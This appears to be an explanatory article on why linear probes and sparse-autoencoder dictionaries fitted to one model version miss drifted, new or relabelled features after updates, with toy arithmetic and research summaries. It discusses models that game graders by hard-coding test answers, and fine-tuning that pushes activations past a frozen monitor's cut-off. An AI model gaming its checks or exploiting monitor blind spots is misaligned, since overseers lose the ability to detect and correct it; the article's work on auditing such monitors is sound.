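# Stale interpretability tools: how probes and dictionaries built for an older model miss what an updated model has learned

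## Why a probe or dictionary belongs to one version of a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Two of its common tools for language models are the probe, a small classifier that tests for one named property, and the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Auditors use both to look for things that a model's answers may not show, such as deception or cheating on a task. Researchers fit each tool to the internal states of one version of a model. Developers then change the model, often several times, while the tool stays the same. The tool is then stale, and its readings may no longer mean what they did when someone last checked them.

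### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, and that vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, the layers share a running vector known as the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer ℓ as

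x(ℓ) = x(0) + Σ [attention(k) + MLP(k)], summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x(0) is the token's starting vector, attention(k) brings in information from other tokens, and MLP(k) is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The input to a probe at layer 20 includes everything that layers 1 to 20 have added to the sum, so changing layer 3 alone still changes that input.

A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any tool has a label for it. Barez and colleagues say that a feature must predict the presence of some concept, and that changing it must change the model's behaviour accordingly. Many methods also assume that a feature is a direction, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on this assumption, which the survey treats as a hypothesis that holds for some concepts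 and fails for others.

A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w a vector of weights and b a constant. A score above zero counts as a detection. Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers, and a probe for cheating with w = (1, −1, 0) and b = −1. On the activation (2.0, 0.3, 0.4) the score is 2.0 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, a detection. On (0.8, 0.3, 0.4) it is −0.5, and the probe stays silent. The third number has weight zero and never matters. To find w and b, researchers collect activations on examples they have already labelled and adjust the weights until the scores separate the two classes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used up to 1,000 labelled prompts per property and took the activation at the last token of each prompt.

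A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties in advance. An encoder turns the activation into a list f of strengths, one for each dictionary entry. A sparsity rule σ sets most of them to zero. A decoder then adds up the dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its strength, to give a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(Wx + c)

x̂ = Df + a

The columns of D are the dictionary. One entry, with its strength and usually a human-readable label, is a latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, chose that word to keep what the autoencoder has learned apart from the features of the model. Sparsity rules differ. Some dictionaries keep only the k largest strengths, some penalise the sum of the strengths, and those of McDougall and colleagues give each latent its own threshold and zero whatever falls below it. In its basic form, the training loss for a dictionary with such thresholds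 is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term measures the error in the copy, the second counts the latents in use, and λ sets how much an additional latent must reduce the error to be worth using. For the dictionaries they released, McDougall and colleagues replaced the count with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the count and a target, and added a second penalty on latents that fire very often.

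Suppose the toy model has a dictionary of two latents, "cheating" along (1, 0, 0) and "software tests" along (0, 1, 0), each with a threshold of 0.5. On the activation x = (2.0, 0.3, 0.4), the cheating latent fires at 2.0. The tests latent would come to 0.3, which is below its threshold, so it is set to zero. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore (2.0, 0, 0). The difference, x − x̂ = (0, 0.3, 0.4), is called the reconstruction error, or the residual (unrelated to the residual stream), and its squared length is 0.25. The 0.3 is lost to the threshold, and the 0.4 is lost because no latent covers the third direction. Real dictionaries have far more latents than the activation has numbers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries for one model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

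The usual summary of the error over many tokens is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − mean‖²

E stands for the average over a dataset and "mean" for the average activation. The FVU is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for always guessing the mean. If the toy dictionary's squared error averages 0.25 and the activations lie at an average squared distance of 1.25 from their mean, the FVU is 0.2. The three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the model they were trained for, an FVU of 0.35 or less. So a large residual is normal even before the model is updated, and because FVU is an average, a dictionary can miss something rare with almost no effect on it.

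### What the fitting ties to one version

An update is any change that turns one version of a model into the next. It may be fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training on scores given to the model's own outputs), quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) or further pretraining on general text. Duan also requires that the architecture and tokenizer interface stay the same, which makes it possible to reuse an old tool because, for example, layer 12 before the update lines up with layer 12 after it. The old tool then runs on the new model without an error message. But nothing in the model's training loss keeps the tool accurate, and several parts of the tool depend on how the old version happened to arrange its activations.

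A dictionary's encoder is fitted to the version of the model it was trained on. The encoder and its thresholds separate real signals from weak overlap between neighbouring directions, and training tunes them to the signal strengths typical of that version. If an update makes a feature weaker, the feature can fall below its threshold, and the dictionary will then fail to detect it even though the model still uses it.

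A dictionary's decoder vectors point along directions that helped reconstruct the old model's activations on a particular body of text. A feature that was absent from those activations, or very rare in them, did little or nothing to lower the training loss, so the dictionary has no entry for it. A dictionary can also miss features of the model it was trained on, and McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much a dictionary misses that a wider one would capture.

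Labels also depend on the old version, though less obviously. Templeton and colleagues studied the production version of Claude 3 Sonnet. For their worked examples, they showed texts from the twenty that activated each latent most strongly, and they had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activating samples per latent against the proposed meaning. These ratings test whether the concept is present when the latent fires. They had more trouble measuring whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. A label therefore summarizes the texts on which a latent fired, in one model and on one dataset. The dictionary's calculations don't use the label, and the label isn't updated automatically when the model changes.

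A probe's fitted parts are its weights and its cut-off, which is easy to overlook. After an update, a probe can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones but give every prompt a lower score. Some harmful prompts then fall below the old cut-off and are missed, though a lower cut-off would catch them.

People also choose what to probe for based on their concerns at the time. Duan tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. These are sensible targets for a chat model, but none of them covers a model cheating on its tasks, and recalibrating the probes would not change that.

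### Why auditors keep old tools

The main argument for reusing probes and dictionaries is that making new ones takes a lot of work and computing, especially for dictionaries. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and often for several places within a layer. McDougall and colleagues covered three places in every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the whole suite required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. The latents also have to be labelled. In the scoring method of McDougall and colleagues, a language model compares texts where a latent fires with texts where it does not, writes an explanation, and then has to use that explanation to sort a shuffled list. Repeating this for every latent in a large dictionary takes considerable work. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*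 (2026), another survey, notes that training SAEs can take so many resources that researchers train them for only some layers or some models.

Releases come quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's pre-release tests, is dated 28 May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. These dates are only a loose guide to the number of updates in the strict sense, because the products may not share an architecture. A company also has more versions of its models than it releases. The September card mentions snapshots from various points in training, and anyone who wants to follow a property through training has to measure it in each snapshot.

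Even with ample resources, McDougall and colleagues made their dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by taking those of the pretrained versions and training them further on conversations. They say this is faster and keeps the latents of the two versions directly comparable. An auditor who trains a new dictionary from scratch loses that comparability, because latent 4,012 in the new dictionary may have nothing to do with latent 4,012 in the old one.

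Refitting a probe takes comparatively little work if someone still has the labelled examples. Old probes stay in use instead because people assume that routine updates won't change the representation the probe reads, an assumption Duan calls an implicit contract.

### Drift, absent features and wrong labels

Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning to write code, which a program called a grader scores. The model learns to write code that passes the grader's checks without solving the task. Something like this does happen. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic took transcripts that led up to a misaligned action and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks was one of the two behaviours that increased most between the pretrained and final models, though Anthropic cautions that a pretrained model's natural behaviour in such settings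 is hard to define.

An auditor now applies the old toy probe and two-latent dictionary to the updated model. The exploit could appear in the model's activations in three ways.

| Case | Activation | Probe score | "Cheating" latent | "Software tests" latent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, before the update | (2.0, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Drift | (1.4, 1.4, 0.4) | −1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
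| Absent feature | (0.3, 0.2, 2.0) | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 4.13 |
| Wrong label | (0.2, 1.5, 0.4) | −2.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

In drift, the model still represents the property the tool was built for, but along a different direction or at a different strength. The toy signal has kept about the same strength but turned by about 35 degrees, which is enough to change the probe's output from a detection to a confident negative. A probe refitted with w = (1, 1, 0) and the same b would score the turned signal at 1.8. Duan found this pattern in real models. Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of what the frozen probes had lost, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Fine-tuning degraded the frozen probes far more often than quantization did, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same difference.

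*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B against a frozen harmfulness probe. Over the first five steps, the model's activations moved across the probe's fixed cut-off. In runs where the researchers kept refitting the probe, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. Because this training deliberately pushed against the probe, the results are little guide to how far an ordinary update would shift the activations or the probe's direction.

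An absent feature is one that the updated model has but the old tool has no latent or probe for. In this example, the model has learned to represent what this grader will check, along the third number. The probe gives that number no weight. Neither latent reaches its threshold, so the whole activation is left in the residual. The resulting error of 4.13 is easier to notice in this toy example than it would be in practice. A large dictionary has many latents that overlap a little with any new direction and can absorb part of it, and a feature that is active on one token in a hundred thousand barely changes the average error.

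A label becomes wrong when an old latent starts firing for a new reason. The "software tests" latent used to fire on text about testing code. In the updated model, it also fires when the model is working out which tests it can get away with satisfying. Error measures don't reveal the problem because the dictionary reconstructs cheating better than it did before the update. The label doesn't look suspicious either, since a coding model would be expected to represent software tests. A wrong label can overlap with an absent feature when the dictionary lacks the right latent and the nearest old one fires instead.

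The evidence for wrong labels is less direct than the evidence for drift. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual SAE features often changed during post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Most labels describe the text that activates a feature, but readers also take them to describe how the feature affects behaviour, and the finding casts doubt only on this second meaning.

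In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models for five generations on the previous generation's output and retuned the original dictionary each time. Reconstruction largely recovered. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all the latents also recovered, but classifiers restricted to the best few stayed worse, so the information had spread over more latents. They explain this by noting that, in a linear autoencoder, rotating the dictionary vectors within the space they span changes what every latent carries but leaves the reconstruction identical. That argument leaves out the sparsity rule, so it shows only that the same thing could happen in a real SAE. The results on their larger model, Gemma-2-2B, were mixed. Still, the findings are a reason not to carry old labels over to a retuned dictionary just because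 its FVU is good.

Of the three failures, only drift makes a tool worse at what it used to do. The probe no longer detects cheating, and an auditor who kept the original labelled examples can show this by running them through the updated model and finding that the score has dropped. Tools with the other two failures still pass this check. A probe for personal information may work as well as ever in a model that has learned to exploit its grader, and the "software tests" latent still fires on every text that someone used to write its label.

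## What a fixed dictionary does with a direction it never learned

The toy dictionary had two vectors for activations of three numbers, so no choice of strengths could have reproduced the absent feature on the third axis. A full-sized dictionary usually doesn't have this limit. A dictionary of 65,000 vectors for activations of 4,096 numbers has about sixteen times as many vectors as it takes to span the space, so some weighted sum of them will match almost any new direction exactly. But that sum may have thousands of terms, while a sparse code uses perhaps a few dozen latents on each token.

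### From the encoder to the error

Suppose an update adds a feature along a unit vector v and changes nothing else. On a token where the feature is active at strength a, the updated activation is

x′ = x + a·v

where x is the activation the old version would have produced. The frozen encoder takes the dot product of x′ with each latent's encoder weights w, so the new feature shifts that latent's input by a·(w·v).

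The arithmetic is easiest under two idealisations. The encoder is tied, meaning that each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder vector d, which has length 1. And v arrives alone, so that x contributes nothing to the latents in question. A latent's input is then a·cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between d and v. If only the best-matching latent fires, the squared error is

‖a·v − (a·cos)·d‖² = a²(1 − cos²)

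If no latent fires, the squared error is a², the whole energy of the new feature.

Let a = 2, and let the best-matching decoder vector have a cosine of 0.3 with v. The energy is then 4, and the latent's input is 0.6. With a threshold of 1, the latent doesn't fire, and all 4 units of energy go to the error. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires at 0.6 and recovers 0.36 units. The remaining 3.64, or 91%, still go to the error, and the auditor also sees a moderately active latent whose label describes some other feature.

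A lower threshold adds a misleading reading and recovers very little. A stronger feature doesn't help much either. At a = 4, the latent fires at 1.2, above the threshold of 1, but the share it recovers is still cos², or 9%.

For a direction v unrelated to anything in the dictionary, a cosine of 0.3 would be an unusually good match. The cosines between a random v and a set of fixed vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The largest of 65,000 such cosines is typically a little over four standard deviations, or about 0.07. At that cosine, the best latent recovers less than half a percent of v's energy, and v would need a strength of about 7 to push that latent over a threshold of 0.5. Because the dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and each recovers so little, recovering half the energy of this one feature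 would take well over a hundred latents. A much larger dictionary would hardly help, since the best cosine among a million random vectors is only about 0.08.

The features that training adds are unlikely to point in random directions, because they develop in a network that already represents related things, so I would treat 0.07 as a pessimistic reference point. How often updates create new directions is an empirical question.

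The encoder doesn't seem to be the main bottleneck, even though it makes a single pass and doesn't search for a good combination of latents. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) kept the decoders of several published dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoders with a greedy search that used as many latents per activation as before. This lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 3 to 5%. The dictionaries were reconstructing the model they were made for, however, so the result doesn't measure how much a search would help with a new direction.

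### When the idealisations fail

Most current dictionaries have an untied encoder, so a latent may respond to v more strongly than its decoder vector warrants. If the latent fires at strength s, the squared error is

a² − 2·a·s·cos + s²

With a = 2 and cos = 0.3 as before, a latent that fires at s = 1.5 gives an error of 4 − 1.8 + 2.25 = 4.45, compared with 4 if it did not fire. A new feature therefore adds more to the error than its own energy whenever s exceeds 2·a·cos.

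A new feature is usually active alongside other features on the same token, and some latents will already be close to their thresholds. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.9. A new feature with strength 2 and cosine 0.07 adds 0.14, which raises the input to 1.04 and switches the latent on, although the feature named by its label is no stronger than before. If the cosine is instead −0.15, a latent that would have fired at 1.2 has its input reduced to 0.9 and does not fire. An auditor could easily mistake this for drift in the old signal, but that signal is unchanged and the cause is a direction the dictionary never covered. In dictionaries that keep only the k largest strengths, any latent that the new feature pushes into the top k also displaces another.

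*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a convenient assumption, that adding an independent feature adds that feature's latents and removes none of those already active. Its toy study used dictionaries trained on synthetic activations to compare the latents active for two known features together with those active for each one alone. The results suggest that sets of latents can combine this way under controlled conditions. A real activation contains many more features, so the worked example is best read as a guide to the size of the effect on one token, not as a forecast of which latents will fire.

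### What the reconstruction error already contains

When a·v goes to the error, it adds to considerable error that is already there. Engels and colleagues studied this existing error in dictionaries applied to the same models they were trained on, so none of it came from an update. They used 329 published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text.

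They model the error as a sum of three things:

error = features without a latent + dense part + introduced error

The features without a latent are ones the model has but the dictionary did not learn, usually because they are rare. Engels and colleagues also call these absent features, though they mean features missing from a dictionary that matches its model. The dense part is whatever in the activation is not a sparse sum of directions, such as noise or a nonlinear representation. The introduced error comes from the dictionary itself, as when a latent fires at the wrong strength or along a slightly wrong direction.

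Nobody can observe these components directly, so Engels and colleagues estimated related quantities. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the dictionary. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance of the error's squared length for nearly every dictionary outside the earliest and latest layers. Engels and colleagues had expected much lower figures. Their explanation is that a feature without a latent passes straight into the error, where a linear map can pick it out if it lies roughly at right angles to the features the dictionary reconstructs.

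The nonlinear error is the part of the activation that neither the reconstruction nor the linear map accounts for. In the middle layers the researchers examined most closely, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew wider with the number of active latents held fixed, while the total error kept falling. So the error that shrinks with width must be in the linearly predictable part, which is where the researchers place the features that have no latent.

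Finally, they fitted a curve to the total FVU as a function of width and extrapolated to its limit, which they took as the FVU that even an enormous dictionary would leave. In an invented example, a dictionary has an FVU of 0.30, the curve levels off at 0.22, and nonlinear error accounts for 0.15. Features without a latent then account for 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, and the remaining 0.07 is linear error that more width would not remove.

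Engels and colleagues tested this breakdown on synthetic data. They fed a dictionary's own reconstructions back through it, so they knew every direction present, and added noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built the synthetic activations from random vectors, and in some other layers the nonlinear error did fall somewhat as dictionary width increased. The split between linear and nonlinear error is measured, but the figure for features without a latent relies on extrapolating a curve.

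The model also uses what the dictionary misses. Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with the dictionary's reconstructions, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. When they trained a new dictionary on each kind of error, the one for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for nonlinear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points easier to explain. The differences are modest, but they fit the idea that more of the linear error consists of features a dictionary could have learned.

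By the same reasoning, a new direction v that activates no latents should end up mostly in the linear error, because projecting x′ onto v recovers a·v as long as the old activations varied little along v. But the linear error already contains features of the old version that the dictionary didn't learn, so identifying v requires a statistical comparison between the two versions.

Widening the dictionary fixes only one of these problems. A wider dictionary trained on the old model's activations will pick up more of that model's rare features, but it will still miss every feature that the update added.

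Some of what an update adds may also be hard for any sparse dictionary to represent. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026) proposes that activations contain a dense component, confined to a few dimensions, that matters to the model's computation but that no sparse code describes well. Its test placed a 24-dimensional linear channel alongside an ordinary dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the channel reduced the number of latents firing on a large share of tokens by up to 84% and improved probes restricted to a few latents. If an update mainly changed this dense component, for example by shifting activations slightly on every token, even a newly trained dictionary might have no single latent where an auditor could see the change.

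### Which features can stay in the error

Engels and colleagues treat a feature's frequency as the main thing that decides whether it gets a latent. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that it also matters when the feature is active relative to the latents that exist. His theory, from June 2026, concerns dictionaries that penalise the sum of the strengths:

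average of ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ·(sum of strengths)

The latents' strengths cannot be negative, and each dictionary vector has length 1. Dorrell leaves out the encoder and asks when a solution is stable, meaning that no small change to those strengths would lower the loss. Further training will move an unstable solution.

Consider a feature that the dictionary leaves entirely in the error. Let s be its strength on each token minus its average strength, and σ² the variance of that strength. For each latent, let cos be the cosine between the latent's vector and the missing feature. Stability requires

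λ·min(s)/σ² ≤ −cos ≤ λ·max(s)/σ²

where the minimum and maximum run over only those tokens on which the latent is off. The condition weighs a gain against a cost. If the latent took over some of the missing feature's activity, the reconstruction would improve to the extent that the two directions align, but the latent would have to fire on more tokens and pay the penalty there.

For a rare feature that is either off or on at strength a, independently of the latent, the condition is roughly a·cos ≤ λ when the cosine is positive. This is the comparison from the worked example, with the sparsity penalty λ replacing the threshold. A feature with a = 2 and a best cosine of 0.3 can stay in the error if λ is at least about 0.6. If its best cosine is 0.07, a λ of 0.14 is enough. So a rare, independent feature that resembles nothing in the dictionary can stay in the error even after training has converged.

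The outcome is different for a feature that is active only when a particular latent is. Dorrell gives the example of a dictionary with a latent for dogs but none for labradors. The labrador feature is off whenever the dog latent is off, and s takes a single value on all those tokens. The permitted range for the cosine then shrinks to a point, which the actual cosine will almost never equal. An optimal dictionary must therefore include the labrador direction in the dog latent, however different the two directions are.

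Retuning an old dictionary on the updated model can therefore mislead an auditor. Suppose the model's exploit feature is active only on text about software tests, where the "software tests" latent already fires. The theory predicts that retuning will tilt that latent towards the exploit. The error falls, but the latent now mixes software tests with the exploit under its old label. If the exploit feature is instead independent of every old latent, retuning the existing latents may leave it in the error. Dorrell also shows that bringing a spare latent into use lowers the loss if the error vector on any token is longer than λ, so an auditor who retunes would benefit from adding spare latents.

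A frozen dictionary on an updated model is not at an optimum, and Dorrell suggests using that as a quick diagnostic. He checked a related condition, which limits how pairs of latents may fire together, on a dictionary trained on web text at one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Among about 3,700 latents, he found no violations on the text the dictionary was trained on or on English Wikipedia. He found violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and their number grew as he moved the dictionary to layers further from its own. The condition on the error also failed most clearly on code.

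One latent that violates Dorrell's conditions encodes islands and beaches on web text but fires on indentation in code. Its label is wrong in the sense used earlier, even though the model's weights did not change. Dorrell varied the data and the layer, and nobody has tested whether an ordinary update produces violations of a similar size. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary may meet them and still fit the model badly. Dorrell also derived them for an idealised dictionary without an encoder, whereas many of the newest dictionaries use thresholds or keep the k largest strengths.

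### Whether the error carries meaningful information

Everything so far allows that the error holds features, but they might all be trivial. A linear probe gives a direct way to check, because its score splits exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error e = x − x̂:

w·x + b = w·x̂ + w·e + b

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made this split for a probe that detects reward hacking in code by separating correct programs from ones that hard-code the answers to the visible tests. They ran the probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a published dictionary for the same layer. The reconstruction supplied 1.00 of the probe's 3.84 margin, and the error supplied the other 2.84, or 74%. They then removed the 50 latents that best accounted for the probe's score in the reconstruction. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions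 when it ran on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it ran on the full activation.

An auditor working from that dictionary alone would have missed most of a signal for cheating on code, and a model update was not the cause. This result comes from a single probe on a single layer, which Tiwari and colleagues ran as a side check before concluding that the dictionary was unsuitable for their method. But in their main case, a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B, the dictionary captured much of what mattered. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, and removing just 16 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents flipped 12.1%. The share of a signal that ends up in the error seems to vary a lot between cases, so an auditor has to measure it.

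*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) bears more directly on updates because it looks for traces of fine-tuning. It studies membership inference, the task of telling whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The study splits each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the residual, and trains a separate detector on each part to recognise documents used in fine-tuning. Separate training matters, since a detector trained on whole activations might do badly on one of the parts merely because its training included no such inputs.

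In controlled experiments on Pythia, a family of small open models, detection got weaker when the detector had only the reconstruction, and detectors trained on the residual recovered much of the lost signal. Detection worked better from the residual than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and dictionary, which covered six architecture families. Vector length, document length and word counts could not account for the pattern, and neither could chance, which was tested by shuffling the labels. Methods that try to protect privacy or safety by suppressing latents may therefore fall short, because evidence about the training data can survive in the residual, which they leave unchanged.

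I think this is good evidence that the residual contains real information about an update, but weaker evidence that it contains a new feature. Fine-tuning on a document may cause small shifts in many directions, and a trained detector can add them up even if none is large enough to justify its own latent. A signal in the residual may also belong to a feature already in the dictionary. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the Gemma 2 dictionaries were about 10% shorter than the original activations. When a latent reproduces a feature at 90% of its strength, the other 10% stays in the residual, where a detector may be able to read it with less interference from everything else.

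Neither study shows that the error contains a hidden goal. One started from labelled examples of hard-coded solutions and the other from labelled fine-tuning documents, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such labels. To show that the error contains a goal, researchers would need a model known to have one, a signal for that goal that the latents don't capture, and an intervention on that part of the activation that changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Engels and colleagues showed that the error affects behaviour by restoring parts of it, but the behaviour they measured was the prediction of ordinary text.

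### Why a low error does not settle what survived

A dictionary with very low error may still have these problems. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that error and sparsity together do not determine which properties a linear probe can still read from the reconstruction. For example, suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One dictionary reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per example, but the first dictionary distorts only a readout of the first number, while the other distorts only a readout of the second.

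To measure such distortion, Deshpande fits one regularised linear probe to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and compares their predictions over many possible targets. He then adds this disagreement to the training loss. On one layer of GPT-2 small, in three pairs of training runs, the new loss reduced the distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%, while the reconstruction error stayed the same or improved very slightly. So two dictionaries that score the same on the usual measures can differ in what they preserve.

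The new dictionaries clearly did better on 67% to 69% of the random targets that Deshpande tried, but the ordinary ones clearly did better on 9% to 10%. When he put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, the new dictionaries did slightly better on ordinary text, but accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a test that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence. In a pair of dictionaries for a Pythia model, the new loss did not make named concepts easier to read from a handful of latents. He also refitted his probes to each reconstruction, so a frozen probe could do worse than these figures suggest.

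*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more basic reason not to rely on reconstruction. It compared ordinary dictionaries with versions in which key components stayed fixed at random values throughout training. Some of these versions matched the fully trained dictionaries in both explained variance and the interpretability of their latents. A low FVU on an updated model is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary contains the model's features, old or new.

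Deshpande's method can also protect chosen readouts. When he declared in advance which family of properties mattered, the median distortion for that family fell from 0.176 to 0.133 on synthetic data, and reconstruction was not visibly worse. An auditor could use this to keep known safety properties readable, but it helps little with a property that first appears after an update. In a simplified version of the problem, where the reconstruction may use only a limited number of dimensions, the penalty for dropping a direction is σ² under the ordinary loss and (σ²/(σ² + nλ))² under Deshpande's. Here σ² measures how much the n training activations vary along that direction, and λ is now the probe's regularisation. Both penalties are zero for a direction along which the old model's activations did not vary.

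## How much of an update is new to the old dictionary

An old dictionary works well on an updated model as long as the new version keeps using directions that the old version used. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some think fine-tuning mostly reuses the features built in pretraining and changes when and how strongly they are active. If so, an old dictionary still has the vectors it needs, and its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) should hardly rise. Others think some updates add features, or change existing ones so much that an old dictionary can't describe the new model.

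If the reuse view is right, the old dictionary will still reconstruct the updated model's activations well, but its labels may be wrong because old latents will fire in new situations. Evidence for reuse therefore makes it less likely that the dictionary is missing features and more likely that its labels are wrong.

### From base models to chat models

Most tests of transfer use a base model, which has had only pretraining, and the chat model fine-tuned from it to follow instructions. Early tests in 2024 covered three small open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each, researchers trained one dictionary on a middle layer of the base model and another on the same layer of the chat model, using text from the Pile, a large public collection. They then applied each dictionary to the other model.

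The researchers measured squared error, explained variance and the number of active latents. They also put the reconstruction back into the model and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. The chat version of Mistral-7B had a prediction loss of 1.70 unmodified and 10.37 with the activation set to zero. Reconstructing the activation with the base model's dictionary gave nearly the same loss as using the chat model's own dictionary, but took more latents. Results for Qwen were similar. The researchers cautioned that zeroing the whole activation is an unrealistic baseline, and almost any reconstruction looks good compared with it.

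The transfer failed in two cases. The first involved a few activations in each model that are far larger in magnitude than the rest, mostly at the start-of-text token or the first line break. They made up about 0.2% of the activations in Mistral-7B, but dictionaries from the other version reconstructed them so badly that the researchers left them out of the main figures. The second case was Gemma 2B, where the dictionaries did not transfer at all. The researchers attributed this to the unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions.

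*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also from 2024, studied updates that teach a skill by applying published base-model dictionaries to Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems and Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. For Mistral, the FVU rose from 0.32 to 0.42, but the extra prediction loss from splicing in the reconstruction rose only from 0.15 to 0.16. For Gemma, the FVU rose from 0.03 to 11.27, about eleven times the error of always guessing the average activation, and the extra prediction loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21.

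The Python version of Gemma was built on the chat model, and transfer to the chat model had already failed, so the Gemma result doesn't show that learning Python breaks dictionaries. Both tests also used the dictionaries' training text, which had no particular emphasis on code or mathematics, so they measured how the update changed the processing of ordinary text.

A collapse like Gemma's is easy to detect before running a dictionary. The average cosine between old and new activations was 0.67 for Gemma, compared with 0.96 for Mistral. Mistral's result is harder to interpret. Its 0.10 rise in FVU could come from a small loss of precision everywhere or from a few features that the dictionary lacks, and an average can't show which.

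### The feature-drift hypothesis

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the close similarity between a chat model's activations and its base model's only partly explains why a dictionary transfers successfully. It proposes that the dictionary's vectors stay relevant while the pattern of active latents changes, and it calls this change feature drift. The term is broader than drift as used so far, because it also covers latents that fire in new contexts, whose labels an auditor would find wrong.

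The researchers studied six base models and their chat versions: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). They trained a dictionary at an early, a middle and a late layer of each base model. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web-style text. Switching from that text to chat conversations, still in the base model, raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%. Then switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models, despite having only a quarter as much training data.

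So the old dictionaries lost more from the change of text than from the change of model. An auditor who tests an old dictionary with the old model on web text, and then with the new model on conversations, will blame the update for a loss that comes mostly from the switch to conversations. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little from either change, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models.

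To test their hypothesis, they ran each base model and its chat version on identical text and kept only the tokens where the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9. In the typical model this left 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then computed two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = (latents active in both versions) / (latents active in either version)

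Here x̂_chat is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. An explained ratio of 1 or more would have counted against the hypothesis, because the base activation would then be at least as close to the chat activation as the dictionary's reconstruction is. An intersection ratio near 1 would also have counted against it, because the same latents would be firing in both versions. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 active latents per version, the two versions shared roughly 18 to 67 of them.

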